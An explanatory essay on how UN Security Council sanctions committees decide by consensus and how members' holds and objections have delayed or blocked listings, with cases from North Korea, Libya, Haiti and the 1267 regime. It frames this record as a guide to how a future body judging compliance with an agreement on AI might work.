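# Consensus and holds in UN Security Council sanctions committees, and what they imply for judging AI compliance

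## What are the Security Council's sanctions committees, and what do they decide?

A United Nations sanctions committee consists of fifteen diplomats, one from each state on the Security Council, and runs a single set of sanctions on the Council's behalf. It decides which people, companies and ships to put on the sanctions list, which exemptions to grant, and how to respond when investigators report a breach. The Council created the first such committee in 1968 to oversee its sanctions on Southern Rhodesia. The United Nations (2023) counted 31 sanctions regimes since then, 14 of them still in force, including those on North Korea, Libya, Somalia and the armed groups ISIL and Al-Qaida.

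### The Council and its vote

Five of the Council's fifteen members hold permanent seats: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which every UN member state sits, elects the other ten to two-year terms. The UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and all UN members agree to carry out its decisions, including decisions they had no vote on.

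The Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Article 41 of the United Nations Charter. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may choose measures short of armed force and call on UN members to apply them. These can include cutting economic relations, transport and communications, and breaking off diplomatic relations. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council put sanctions on the whole Iraqi economy. Every new regime since 2004 has been narrower. Most combine an arms embargo with travel bans and asset freezes for named people and organisations, and some also ban particular goods such as charcoal or petroleum.

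Article 29 lets the Council set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs for its work. A resolution that imposes sanctions usually uses both articles, laying down the measures and creating a committee to administer them.

Such a resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A permanent member's negative vote is the veto. An abstention does not count as one, and neither does staying away. A vote of 17 September 2026 shows the arithmetic. The United States had drafted a resolution to extend, for another year, the mandate of the experts who were to monitor the UN's sanctions on Iran. As The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) records, eleven members voted for the draft, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and the draft failed because Russia and China voted against it. (On procedural matters, such as the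 Council's agenda, nine votes are enough and the veto does not apply.)

The Charter has only a narrow rule against judging one's own case. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully under Chapter VI. According to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by the New York organisation Security Council Report, this duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council imposes sanctions. A member may therefore vote on sanctions in a dispute to which it is a party. Even under Chapter VI the rule has fallen out of use, and no member has abstained because of it since 1960.

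### Who sits on a committee

Every sanctions committee has the same fifteen members as the Council. Most take their short names from the resolution that founded them. The 1718 Committee, for North Korea, dates from 2006, and the 1970 Committee, for Libya, dates from 2011. The 1267 Committee, for ISIL and Al-Qaida, dates from 1999, when the Council adopted Resolution 1267 against the Taliban.

An ambassador from one of the Council's elected members normally chairs each committee, and the same ambassador often chairs more than one. Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists Samuel Žbogar of Slovenia as chair of the committees on Iraq and Lebanon, and Michael Imran Kanu of Sierra Leone as chair of those on the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan. The chair convenes the members, circulates proposals in writing, and reports to the Council on the committee's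 work, but cannot settle a disagreement. Committees decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes when no member objects. Any member can suspend a proposal by placing a hold on it, which is a notice that the member needs more time or information.

Members must also agree on who chairs the committees. By mid-September 2026 they had not agreed on any chairs for that year, and the Council's president, an office that rotates monthly among the members, had been standing in. Some routine work continued. On 4 September, for example, the 1267 Committee amended entries on its list (UN Security Council, 2026).

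The committees meet in private, so outsiders depend on what the members choose to disclose, mainly through notices of new listings, occasional open briefings for other states, and an annual report that the committee itself approves.

### What the committees decide

One of those annual reports, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018), illustrates the committees' work fairly well. It covers the sanctions on North Korea, which by then were among the widest the Council had imposed: an arms embargo, bans on goods for nuclear and missile programmes, on trade in coal, minerals and fuel, and on luxury goods, limits on financial services, travel bans and asset freezes. Karel van Oosterom, the Dutch ambassador, chaired the committee that year.

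The decision with the most direct effect is the designation, or listing, of a person, company or ship. On 30 March 2018 the North Korea committee designated 27 ships, and on 16 October it added three more. A committee can list only targets that meet the criteria in the Council's resolutions, which differ between sanctions regimes. They include supporting weapons programmes under the North Korea sanctions, and obstructing humanitarian aid or recruiting children under several of the African ones.

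The committee also grants exemptions, which permit, case by case, something the sanctions would otherwise forbid. In 2018 it approved 15 requests from states, UN bodies and other international organisations that wanted to carry out assistance and relief work in North Korea. It also approved one request about a bank account and one about a joint venture. The provisions that allow exemptions take up seventeen paragraphs of the annual report, which gives some idea of how much ordinary activity the sanctions affected. The report doesn't give the number of requests received, so readers can't calculate what share the committee approved.

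Committees also spend a good deal of time giving guidance to states. Governments have to turn the resolutions into instructions for customs officers, banks and harbour masters, and they often want to know what a clause means. On 6 August 2018 the North Korea committee adopted a notice explaining how to apply for a humanitarian exemption. Several UN agencies also wrote to ask whether their own projects in North Korea were compatible with the sanctions. According to the annual report, the committee answered "some of those requests". The report has no information on what happened to the others.

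The committee's mandate also requires it to examine alleged violations and take "appropriate action". For example, a committee that learns of a suspicious cargo might write to the state where the ship is registered and ask for an account of the voyage. If the answer does not satisfy the members, they can go as far as listing the ship. The annual report contains almost nothing on this part of the mandate. It does not give the number of allegations the committee examined in 2018 or any conclusions about them.

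A committee also receives reports from its panel of experts and decides what to do about their recommendations. The 1718 Committee's panel presented a report to the committee on 21 February 2018, and the members considered its recommendations again on 30 April.

### Panels of experts

A panel of experts is a small team of independent specialists who investigate how states carry out a set of sanctions and who is breaking them. Some are called groups of experts or monitoring teams. The Council began using them because diplomats in New York could not see what crossed a border in Central Africa. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, a Harvard Law School guide (Kapoor 2024), starts its main history of these panels in 1995, when the Council sent a commission of inquiry to investigate breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda. Four years later Robert Fowler, who had chaired the committee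 for Angola, proposed that experts trace the arms, oil, diamonds and money of the rebel movement UNITA. The panel reported in March 2000 and named private companies and sitting heads of state. Panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia followed, and by June 2024 nine such bodies served ten of the 14 committees.

The experts serve in a personal capacity, and the UN hires them as consultants rather than staff to protect their independence. That independence is limited because each panel works under its committee's direction and relies on the UN Secretariat for administrative support, and the committee must approve the panel's members before the Secretary-General can appoint them. Panels also lack a common standard of proof. Kapoor describes their methods as ad hoc and flexible, a mixture of field visits, interviews, databases and correspondence with governments. A government that dislikes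 a conclusion can therefore attack the method as well as the facts, although flexible methods are not in themselves evidence of error.

A panel cannot make decisions. It can report that a tanker delivered oil illegally and recommend that the committee add the tanker to the sanctions list, but only the committee or the Council can do so.

The North Korea panel worked on a yearly cycle with two main reports. In 2018, it gave the committee its final report under the old mandate on 1 February. The report went to the Council on 5 March and was published. On 21 March the Council renewed the panel's mandate until April 2019, and in April the Secretary-General appointed eight experts, whose fields included missiles, nuclear issues, finance, customs and maritime transport. They presented a programme of work within days. Their midterm report reached the committee on 3 August and the Council on 7 September.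 The committee's members, the same fifteen states that sit on the Council, had each report for about a month before it went to the Council. The annual report records publication only for the final report.

A panel of experts ends when its mandate expires unless the Council adopts a resolution to renew it, and any permanent member can veto that resolution. Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel in March 2024, which ended the panel but left the committee and the sanctions in place.

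### A year in the 1718 Committee

The committee seldom met, given how much it had to administer. It counted seven informal consultations in 2018, although its own account describes one of them, on 24 August, as a meeting. It did the rest of its business in writing, sending 358 communications about the sanctions to 132 states and other stakeholders that year. It also held one open briefing and five regional meetings to explain the measures to governments. At the end of December its list contained 80 individuals and 75 entities.

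States reported on their own compliance. By then, 111 had sent reports on a 2016 resolution and 66 on the most recent one, adopted in December 2017, for which they had had less time. The panel also gathered information itself, sending 387 letters and visiting 17 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Much of the reason for having a panel is that states have an obvious interest in making their own compliance look good.

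The public record contains very little about the discussions themselves. On 20 August, the members discussed a diplomatic note that Russia had sent five days earlier, but the annual report doesn't describe the note's contents or what anyone thought of it. The entry for 24 August reads, in full, "On 24 August, the Committee held a meeting."

### The question

When a panel reports a breach, the committee deals with both a finding and a response. The finding is a statement of fact about whether somebody kept a rule, with the evidence for it. The response is whatever states decide to do about the finding, such as sending a warning, listing a company, imposing new sanctions, or doing nothing. Governments understandably want control over responses, which can cost them money and damage their relations with other states, but the committee handles findings under the same rule of consensus.

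This may cause little trouble when the evidence points to a state with no seat on the Council and no partner there, but it often points to Council members or their partners. In the September 2026 debate on Iran, the American representative, Jennifer Locetta, accused Russia and China, her country's rivals, of obstructing expert panels because the reports could implicate such states. Russia gave a legal reason for its veto. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), Russia held that the sanctions on Iran had ended in October 2025, so a panel had nothing left to monitor. Whichever explanation is right, the rules let a state help decide what happens to evidence against itself.

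Sanctions committees need every member's consent to decide how to handle a factual finding, so a member accused in the finding can block the decision. Their record over several decades shows what happens to findings under this rule. Any body that the Council set up to judge whether a state had kept an agreement on artificial intelligence would face the same problem. No such body exists, and the sanctions record is the closest available test of how one might work.

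## How do the committees decide, and what is a hold?

Sanctions committees decide by consensus rather than by vote. The chair puts a proposal to the fifteen members, and it passes unless one of them objects. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), the Haiti committee, which the Council set up in 2022, "shall make all decisions by consensus of its Members". The guidelines also cover how long members have to respond, what a hold does, and what the chair can do when members disagree. The Council gives the same basic rule for the 1718 Committee.

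### Consensus, votes and vetoes

A proposal passes by consensus if none of the fifteen members objects, whereas a unanimous vote would require every member to say yes and would record that they had. A government that thinks a proposal is pointless, or hasn't read it, therefore helps to pass it by not objecting. Nobody counts supporters, so the outcome doesn't show how many there were.

Members of the Security Council can abstain, but a sanctions committee has no equivalent. When Russia and China vetoed the draft on experts for the Iran sanctions in September 2026, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, publicly withholding their support without blocking the draft. A committee member with doubts can either stay quiet, which has the same effect as support, or object, which stops the proposal.

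If Pakistan alone had opposed that draft, the Council would have adopted it, because Pakistan is an elected member and has no veto. In a committee, Pakistan's objection would have blocked it. Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* noted in 2006 that all fifteen members have vetoes there. The comparison is a little inexact, because a Council veto is a public vote by a named state, while a committee objection can be a short written message that outsiders never see.

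The hold exists for a member that isn't ready to accept a proposal or to object to it.

### One request from start to finish

In an imaginary case under the Haiti guidelines, a government believes a businessman has been supplying guns to a gang and wants the committee to list him. It submits his name with a statement of case, which explains why he meets the listing criteria and what kind of evidence supports this, such as a panel report, intelligence or court records. The government marks the parts that the committee may publish. The standard for listing is "adequate evidence".

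On Monday 2 March the chair starts the no-objection procedure by circulating the proposal in writing to all the members. They have five working days to respond, so the period ends on Monday 9 March. In an urgent case the chair can set a shorter deadline, though usually no less than two working days.

If no member objects or places a hold by the end of 9 March, the committee has adopted the proposal. The Secretariat adds the name to the list within the next working day and informs the UN's member states. A proposal can therefore go from circulation to a worldwide asset freeze in six working days, without a meeting or any member's explicit approval.

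One written objection before the deadline prevents this. The rules on decision-making do not require the objecting member to give a reason.

Suppose instead that on Friday 6 March a member places a hold. The guidelines describe this as a request for "more time during the no-objection procedure to consider a proposal". The proposal becomes "pending", and the Secretariat notifies the other members. While it is pending, any of them can also place a hold, including members that let the original deadline pass. The proposal stays pending until every member with a hold has lifted it or one of those members objects.

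A member that needs more information can ask the committee to request it from the states concerned or from the panel of experts, but the rules on holds don't prevent a member from delaying a proposal for months without asking any questions.

A hold has a time limit. Six months after the end of the original five-day period (9 September in this case), the proposal "shall be deemed approved" unless the member has turned its hold into an objection. The member can ask for up to three more months, citing "extraordinary circumstances". The extension needs the committee's approval, and since the committee makes all its decisions by consensus, another member could presumably block it. If nobody does, the hold can last until 9 December.

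When the time limit on a hold runs out, the proposal is approved unless a member has objected. A hold alone can only delay a listing, so the limit forces the member that placed it to either object or let the listing go ahead. The member can still delay for nine months and then object, and the objection blocks the listing just as it would have in the first week.

A hold also lapses when the member that placed it leaves the committee. This affects only elected members, who leave after two years. Permanent members never leave, so their holds can run to the time limit. Incoming members learn of all pending matters one month before they join, and one with the same doubts as the departing member can place its own hold if the matter is still pending when it joins.

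When members can't agree, the chair "may undertake such further consultations as may facilitate agreement", or encourage the members concerned to talk to each other. If that fails, the chair may refer the matter to the Security Council. Both steps are optional and neither has a deadline. The chair is normally the ambassador of an elected member and must decide whether a single name is worth confronting a more powerful government.

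### How the rules differ between committees

Each committee writes its own guidelines, although some are very similar. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) describes rules for North Korea that are close to those for Haiti. The UN Security Council's guidance on listing requests for Libya includes the same five-day deadline but no limit on holds. This omission doesn't establish that members can hold a name indefinitely.

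| Committee | Time to object | Limit on a hold | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 (North Korea), as of 2018 | Five working days; usually at least two if urgent | Normally six months | Up to three months, in extraordinary circumstances |
| 1970 (Libya), listing requests | Five working days | None in the public guidance on listing | None in the public guidance on listing |
| 2653 (Haiti), since 2023 | Five working days; usually at least two if urgent | Six months, then approval unless the member objects | Up to three months, in extraordinary circumstances |

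What happens when the committee makes no decision probably matters more than the length of the deadline, and it can differ within a single regime. According to the UN Security Council, some military equipment falls under a carve-out from the Libya arms embargo and can be sent without contacting the committee, such as flak jackets and helmets that journalists and aid workers bring for their own use. Weapons for the Libyan authorities need an exemption, which the committee has to approve. For small arms brought in temporarily for the sole use of UN staff, journalists or aid workers, the state only has to notify the committee and may go ahead unless the committee takes a "negative decision" within five working days.

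A single member can block the weapons for the Libyan authorities, because approval requires consensus, but probably can't block the small arms for UN staff. Those go ahead unless the committee decides against them, and on a plain reading that decision also requires consensus, so all fifteen members would have to go along with it. This resembles, on a small scale, reverse consensus, under which a proposal takes effect unless all members agree to stop it.

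Council members bargain over this difference. In January 2025 they were negotiating a resolution on Libya. The country's sovereign wealth fund, the Libyan Investment Authority, wanted more freedom to manage its frozen assets. The panel of experts had recommended letting the fund place some of its cash in low-risk deposits after notifying the 1970 Committee. A revised draft instead required the committee's approval, so any one member government could have blocked the deposits. According to Security Council Report (2025), China and the "A3 plus" (the African members and Guyana) apparently objected to this requirement and asked for the stricter conditions to be removed.

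Silence can keep a name on a sanctions list as well as add it. A person on the Haiti list may petition for removal through a UN office called the Focal Point for De-listing, which consults the states most concerned. If those states offer no comment within about three months, the office passes the petition to the whole committee. If no member recommends removal within another month, the petition counts as rejected under the UN Security Council's Haiti guidelines.

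### Who learns of a hold

The Secretariat must notify committee members of a hold, but the rule does not require the notice to include a reason. A state that proposed a name but has no seat on the committee may be told less. Under the Haiti guidelines, the committee informs that state of the status of its request "as relevant", and under the 1970 Committee's guidance the state also receives feedback on the status. Neither text entitles the state to know which member placed the hold, or why.

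The guidelines provide for notifying people only after they have been listed. Meetings are closed unless the committee decides, also by consensus, to open them. The panel of experts attends only if the committee invites it, so the experts may learn that their evidence failed to persuade a committee member without learning why.

In February 2016 Venezuela, then president of the Council, proposed in a paper to make the process more open by regularly circulating detailed records of committee meetings (Sievers and Daws 2016, *Note by the President on the Council's subsidiary organs*). Russia objected that this would in effect make the committees' work public, could harm its effectiveness, and would turn sanctions into a "tool for bringing political pressure to bear". The Council instead encouraged chairs to give non-members a brief, agreed summary of relevant meetings. Since members have to agree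 on the summary, a state can presumably keep its hold from being mentioned.

Some chairs have become more open on their own initiative. Sievers and Daws date the change to 2014, when the chairs for Libya, Yemen and several other regimes began to brief the Council at public meetings. In 2018, the established practice for the North Korea chair was still to brief the Council behind closed doors.

Secrecy makes it easier to place a hold, because a government that blocks a listing in private doesn't have to defend its reasons to journalists or to the wider UN membership. It also lets a government lift a hold once it has an answer, without publicly backing down. A hold can prevent a mistake, since a question about a date of birth may stop the committee from freezing the wrong man's bank account. But outsiders can't tell whether a proposal stalled because the evidence was thin or because a member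 used a question as a pretext to protect the target, and they can't count holds to look for a pattern.

### What fifteen possible objectors do to the odds

A simple calculation gives a feel for how demanding the rule is. Suppose each member objects to a given proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* members objects is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one objection is

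1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Let *p* be 5%, so that each government objects to one proposal in twenty. With five possible objectors, the number of states that hold a veto in the Council, at least one objects 23% of the time. With fifteen, at least one objects 54% of the time, so the group would block more than half of the proposals even though each member rarely objects. To bring that figure down to 23%, each of the fifteen would have to object less than 2% of the time.

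Real objections aren't independent, because governments object for reasons tied to particular countries and companies. For example, a committee might receive 100 proposals, 20 of which concern a close partner of one member. If that member objects to all 20 and nobody objects to anything else, the average rate of objection across all fifteen members is only 1.3%. Independent members with that rate would block about 18 of the 100 proposals, which is nearly the same total. But their objections would fall more or less at random, whereas in this committee every proposal about the partner fails and every other proposal passes, so the partner is completely protected even though the committee approves 80% of proposals.

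A government may also decide not to submit a name because it expects a certain member to object, and then there is no hold to count. Even a complete list of holds, if one were public, would therefore understate the effect of the consensus rule.

### Where the rule came from

The UN Charter sets voting rules for the Security Council but not for its sanctions committees. The Council's provisional rules of procedure let it appoint a committee for a specified question, and, as Security Council Report explains, each sanctions committee then determines its own procedures. The committees have written the practice of consensus into their guidelines.

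Deciding by consensus is slightly at odds with the Charter's design. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had failed to centralise decisions on sanctions, and Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions* (2013) counts this among the weaknesses that the Charter corrected. The Charter's drafters gave these decisions to the Council, with a veto for five states. Consensus in the committees also lets the Council's other ten members block decisions about how to apply the sanctions.

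For a long time this affected few cases. After the mandatory sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1968, the Council next imposed them on South Africa in 1977 and then on Iraq in 1990. The Iraq sanctions covered the whole economy, so the 661 Committee had to deal with exemptions for the needs of an entire country, and its members placed holds on a mass scale. During the 1990s the Council added regimes for Somalia, Liberia, the former Yugoslavia, Angola, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Kosovo, most of them narrower than the one on Iraq.

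This change reversed the effect of a single objection. When sanctions cover a whole economy, suppliers need the committee's permission to send goods such as pumps or spare parts, so a member that blocks a request makes the sanctions harsher, whereas a member that blocks a name makes them milder when they apply only to listed people and companies.

The committees adopted and published written rules at different times. The 1267 Committee adopted guidelines in November 2002, three years after the Council created it, and the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2016) list ten rounds of amendments up to December 2016. In March 2006 Security Council Report found that all the existing committees decided by consensus, but they had no uniform rules of procedure and four had not posted their guidelines online. One of the four, the Sudan committee, adopted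 the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2006) that same month and agreed to publish them.

The 1718 Committee took eight months from its creation to agree on guidelines. In the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Committee Adopts Guidelines* (2007), the committee's chair thanked the delegations for a "very constructive approach" and called it essential to the result. The 1970 Committee adopted provisional guidelines at its first meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Concerning Libya Commences Work* (2011).

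Attempts at general reform have not gone far. A working group of the Council spent six years on ways to make sanctions more effective and delivered a report on best practices in December 2006. The Council asked the committees to take note of the report and let the group's mandate expire at the end of that month. According to Sievers and Daws, Australia in November 2014 raised the idea of a new body for general sanctions questions, but the members could not agree on it.

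### The case for consensus

Defenders of the consensus rule can argue that it gives elected members equal standing, that decisions binding every state call for caution, that governments share intelligence more readily when they keep control, and that states comply better with decisions they have accepted.

Equal standing is appealing because it gives elected members, which can be outvoted in the Council, the same power to object in a committee as China or the United States. Elected members also normally chair the committees, and it would be unfair to give them the administrative work without a say in the decisions.

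The members are less equal than they look, however. An elected member's hold lapses when its term ends, and if it objects to something that all the permanent members want, they can seek nine votes in the Council to act despite the objection. A permanent member faces neither problem. Sievers and Daws also report complaints, from workshops on the Council's work, that the permanent members decided among themselves who would chair each committee before consulting the elected members. The Council endorsed a more inclusive process in 2012, but by most accounts nothing really changed. An elected member that wants a committee to act is also worse off than it would be under a majority vote, because any of the other fourteen members can block the action.

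The argument from caution is that committees should have broad agreement before listing someone, which seems reasonable given the consequences. A listing binds every UN member state. Governments have to implement sanctions in domestic law, with criminal penalties for violations, and a listed person may lose access to money and travel almost everywhere.

This is a good reason for a high threshold before a listing, but a poor one for the same threshold before a removal. Because consensus applies to both, a person whom the committee listed by mistake has to satisfy the same fifteen governments to get off the list. Consensus also doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, since a member may object however strong it is. And the argument hardly applies to findings of fact, because a panel's conclusion that a company shipped weapons doesn't freeze any bank accounts until the committee acts on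 it. Governments can insist on caution about the freeze without having the power to block the conclusion.

Consensus may also affect how much intelligence governments share. The Haiti guidelines mention intelligence among the kinds of evidence that can support a listing, and a government may be more willing to show its material to a committee that can't act over its objection. But the power to object doesn't limit what the other fourteen governments do with what they have read. Confidentiality protects the material, and a committee that voted could keep its files just as confidential. Consensus may even force the sponsor to reveal more, because it has to satisfy the most sceptical member, who may also be the one closest to the target. Because the meetings are closed, nobody outside can say which effect is larger.

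Compliance is probably the strongest of the four. Sanctions work only if governments enforce them, and some governments matter far more than others. If the other members could outvote China on a listing that affected trade across its border with North Korea, Chinese customs officers might make less effort to find the goods.

Still, a committee has only fifteen of the UN's 193 member states, and their agreement doesn't ensure that the other 178 comply. In August 2017 the Council tightened the North Korea sanctions in Resolution 2371, which no permanent member opposed, and called on every state to report on implementation within 90 days. A year later, 82 had done so, according to Security Council Report's fact sheet. This suggests that agreement in the Council falls well short of ensuring enforcement, though reports are a crude measure of compliance and the figure can't show how states would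 have behaved after a divided vote. The argument is also only about responses, since states must carry those out but don't have to enforce a finding.

### Sending a blocked matter to the Council

The guidelines allow a deadlocked matter to be referred to the Security Council. How much this helps depends on who objected. If the only objector is an elected member, the Council can override it by adopting a resolution with nine votes. Unless a permanent member vetoes the resolution, seven members would have to withhold their votes to stop it.

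The Council can do a committee's work when its permanent members agree. In 2017 the 1718 Committee added 40 individuals to its list. According to Security Council Report's fact sheet, it added all of them at the request of the Council, made through four resolutions.

When the objector is a permanent member, it can veto the name if the matter is referred to the Council, and it has little reason to let through a name it blocked in the committee. The sponsor also has to draft a resolution and find nine votes for it, which is a lot of effort for one ship or one businessman when the result is so predictable.

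Referring a dispute to the Security Council makes objections public. Russia and China had to vote publicly on the Iran experts in September 2026, and Russia gave a legal reason that other governments could examine and dispute. A permanent member with a weak case might drop a private objection rather than defend it in public, so the threat of referral has some value, though mostly against objections the member doesn't care much about.

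In September 2017 the UN Security Council tried to get round the problem by setting a timetable in advance. It wanted to add more conventional arms-related goods to the North Korea embargo and left the details to the 1718 Committee. The committee had fifteen days to act and report. If it didn't act, the Council would do so itself within seven days of receiving the report. Under such a clause, a hold can gain a member only about three weeks of delay. But the Council would still have had to make the final decision, and any permanent member could have vetoed it. The timetable was credible because the five permanent members had already accepted the principle when they let the resolution pass.

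## How have holds kept people, companies and ships off the sanctions lists?

A government proposing a sanctions listing has to show that the target did what the proposal alleges and that this conduct meets the criteria in the Council's resolutions. Any of the committee's fifteen members can dispute either point. On these grounds, members have kept Russian shipping companies and a Baloch separatist group off the lists and delayed the listing of a Pakistani militant leader for ten years. All five permanent members have blocked some proposals.

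### What a proposal has to show

The Haiti guidelines require "adequate evidence" in the sponsor's statement of case, but what the evidence must prove depends on the sanctions regime. The 1267 Committee lists only people and groups associated with Al-Qaida or ISIL, so a sponsor that proves a group has killed hundreds of people must also prove the association. For North Korea, the criteria for people and companies come from one resolution adopted in 2006 and two adopted in 2013, and the 1718 Committee lists most ships under separate provisions from 2016 and 2017.

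A member can therefore explain a hold by questioning the facts, or by accepting that the target is dangerous but arguing that the criteria don't cover it. No court or outside expert rules on the explanation before the committee decides.

### The Russian ships of August 2018

On 21 August 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two shipping companies from Vladivostok, Primorye Maritime Logistics and Gudzon Shipping, and on six Russian-flagged ships. Brunnstrom (2018), in *U.S. Sanctions Russian Firms, Vessels Over N. Korea Oil Transfers*, names the ships as the Bella, Bogatyr, Neptun, Partizan, Patriot and Sevastopol. The next day the United States asked the 1718 Committee to list the same companies and ships. Members had the usual five working days to respond, until 29 August according to Landry (2018), in *Russia will block US bid for UN blacklist of Russian ships*.

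The public evidence was mainly about one ship. The Treasury alleged that in early 2018 the tanker Patriot transferred 1,500 tons of petroleum to one North Korean ship, the Chong Rim 2, and 2,000 tons to another, the Chon Ma San. The Council had banned such transfers at sea in September 2017. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Blacklists Two More Russian Firms for Sanctions Violations*, the buyer was Taesong Bank, which has ties to Office 39, an organisation that raises money illicitly for North Korea's leaders. Primorye was the Patriot's listed owner and manager, and it shared an address with Gudzon.

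The case against the other five ships was that they belonged to Gudzon. The US notice in the Federal Register (2018) identifies the Sevastopol, for instance, as property in which Gudzon has an interest.

On 23 August, Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the evidence "unconvincing" and said that Russia would oppose the request. Russia blocked it on the day of the deadline, with China's support, according to diplomats quoted in AFP's *Moscow blocks UN sanctions on Russian entities accused of breaking NKorea ban* (2018). This looks like an outright objection rather than a hold, since Nebenzia had ruled out agreement six days earlier. News reports tend to use "block" for both.

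Russia's objection was reasonable for the five ships, because the United States had not publicly accused them of carrying anything. It was weaker for the Patriot, because the Treasury had named the receiving ships, the quantities and the buyer, which an investigator could have checked against tracking data and cargo papers. A panel report that reached the committee the same month also alleged that petroleum products had come off Russian ships. But that report may not have been independent confirmation, because diplomats said Russia was angry at how much American intelligence the panel had used, which Russia considered incorrect (Lederer, 2018, *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report*). Russia's objection stopped the response and also left open whether the Patriot had delivered the oil, on which the committee's annual report for 2018 contains no conclusion.

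Earlier in August, the United States had made a similar request to list the Russian bank Agrosoyuz, two front companies for North Korea, and Ri Jong Won, a North Korean banker based in Moscow. Russia objected on 9 August that the proposal was not "adequately substantiated by sufficient information", according to Reuters' *Russia Objects to U.S. Proposal to Blacklist Russian Bank at UN* (2018). China also objected, according to AFP's *Russia, China block US bid to slap N.Korea sanctions* (2018).

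The Russian Foreign Ministry gave more reasons the next day, in a statement reproduced in *Russia rejects new sanctions on North Korea* (Katzeff Silberstein, 2018). It repeated that the evidence was unconvincing. It also complained that the Americans had artificially shortened the deadline and were using the committee's prestige to justify their own sanctions, and that new sanctions made no sense while tension over North Korea was easing. The last complaint is about American policy, not what the bank did, but the consensus rule lets a member object on such grounds.

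### Masood Azhar

Masood Azhar leads Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan. In 2009, India asked the 1267 Committee to list him, and China, a long-standing ally of Pakistan, blocked the proposal. Firstpost's *JeM chief Masood Azhar designated as a global terrorist by UNSC* reports four attempts to list him in ten years, including one in 2016 that India made with the United States, the United Kingdom and France.

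The fourth attempt to list Azhar followed an attack at Pulwama, in Jammu and Kashmir, on 14 February 2019, for which Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the proposal, and China placed a hold on it in March. None of the other fourteen members blocked it, according to The Pioneer's *UN tags Pak-based JeM chief as ultra after China relents*. China lifted its hold on 1 May, and the committee listed Azhar the same day, subjecting him to an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo.

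China's foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, said that China had studied "revised materials" and no longer objected, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Listing of Maulana Masood Azhar* that the earlier proposals had failed because they "included factors unrelated to the listing rules", and that China had placed its latest hold to bring the proposal into line with the criteria.

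The Pulwama attack may have been one of those factors. The committee listed Azhar for association with Al-Qaida, on grounds that included financing and planning Jaish-e-Mohammed's activities, supplying it with arms and recruiting for it. South Asia Terrorism Portal's *UN designates JeM ‘chief’ Masood Azhar as global terrorist* (2019) points out that the grounds did not mention the attack. The sponsors may have dropped any mention of it to get China's consent, but the earlier drafts aren't public, so outsiders can't check.

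Analysts cited in Zheng's *Why China dropped its opposition* disagreed about why China gave way. Some thought it was worried about diplomatic isolation, while others credited a change of wording that spared Pakistan embarrassment. Both could easily be true, since the new wording would have let China stop being the only holdout without admitting that it had been wrong.

Taken alone, the 2019 hold looks like a reasonable use of the procedure. A member questioned a proposal, the sponsors revised it, and the committee approved it within about two months. The ten-year delay in listing Azhar is harder to defend. The published grounds for listing him don't depend on any event in 2019, and it seems unlikely that the sponsors of three earlier proposals all failed to find acceptable wording. The Pulwama attack probably made it politically harder for China to keep protecting Azhar, but that pressure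 had little to do with whether he met the criteria.

### The Baloch groups

In September 2025 Pakistan and China asked the 1267 Committee to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, an armed separatist group in Pakistan, and its suicide unit, the Majeed Brigade. The United States, the United Kingdom and France placed a hold on the request. They cited insufficient evidence of links to Al-Qaida and ISIL, according to Firstpost's *Pakistan China push to label BLA a terror group blocked*, which relied on the news agency Press Trust of India.

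The state agency Associated Press of Pakistan reported much the same in *UNSC blacklisting of BLA key to sustained regional security, counterterrorism cooperation*. According to that article, the three members' position is that local militant groups don't automatically fall under the committee's mandate, however serious their attacks. Indian and Pakistani agencies would normally slant this story in opposite directions, so their agreement makes the reports of a hold fairly credible, even without a public record from the committee.

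Pakistan gave little public evidence linking the Baloch groups to ISIL or Al-Qaida. Its ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, told the Council that the Baloch groups, ISIL's Afghan branch and Al-Qaida all operated from Afghan sanctuaries, and that the area contained more than 60 terrorist camps. Operating from the same country is weak evidence of association, though Pakistan may have given the committee more in private.

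The proposal was apparently still open on 5 February 2026, when the ambassador urged the Council to "act swiftly" on it (Ali, *Pakistan urges UNSC to sanction BLA*). The same three members blocked it in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *US blocks Pakistan China bid at UN to designate BLA Majeed Brigade*. That was about nine months after Pakistan and China had submitted it, which is the longest a hold can last under the Haiti guidelines. If the 1267 Committee applies the same limit, the three members may have had to turn their hold into an objection, but this is only a guess from the dates.

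The United States already lists the Balochistan Liberation Army as a terrorist organisation under its own law, so it doesn't doubt that the group is violent. This is consistent with blocking the UN listing, because the American list doesn't require a link to Al-Qaida or ISIL. Political interests were also at stake, because a UN listing would have helped Pakistan's campaign against India, and all three blocking members have close relations with India. Pakistan describes the group as "foreign-funded" and calls it Fitna al Hindustan, a name that points to India.

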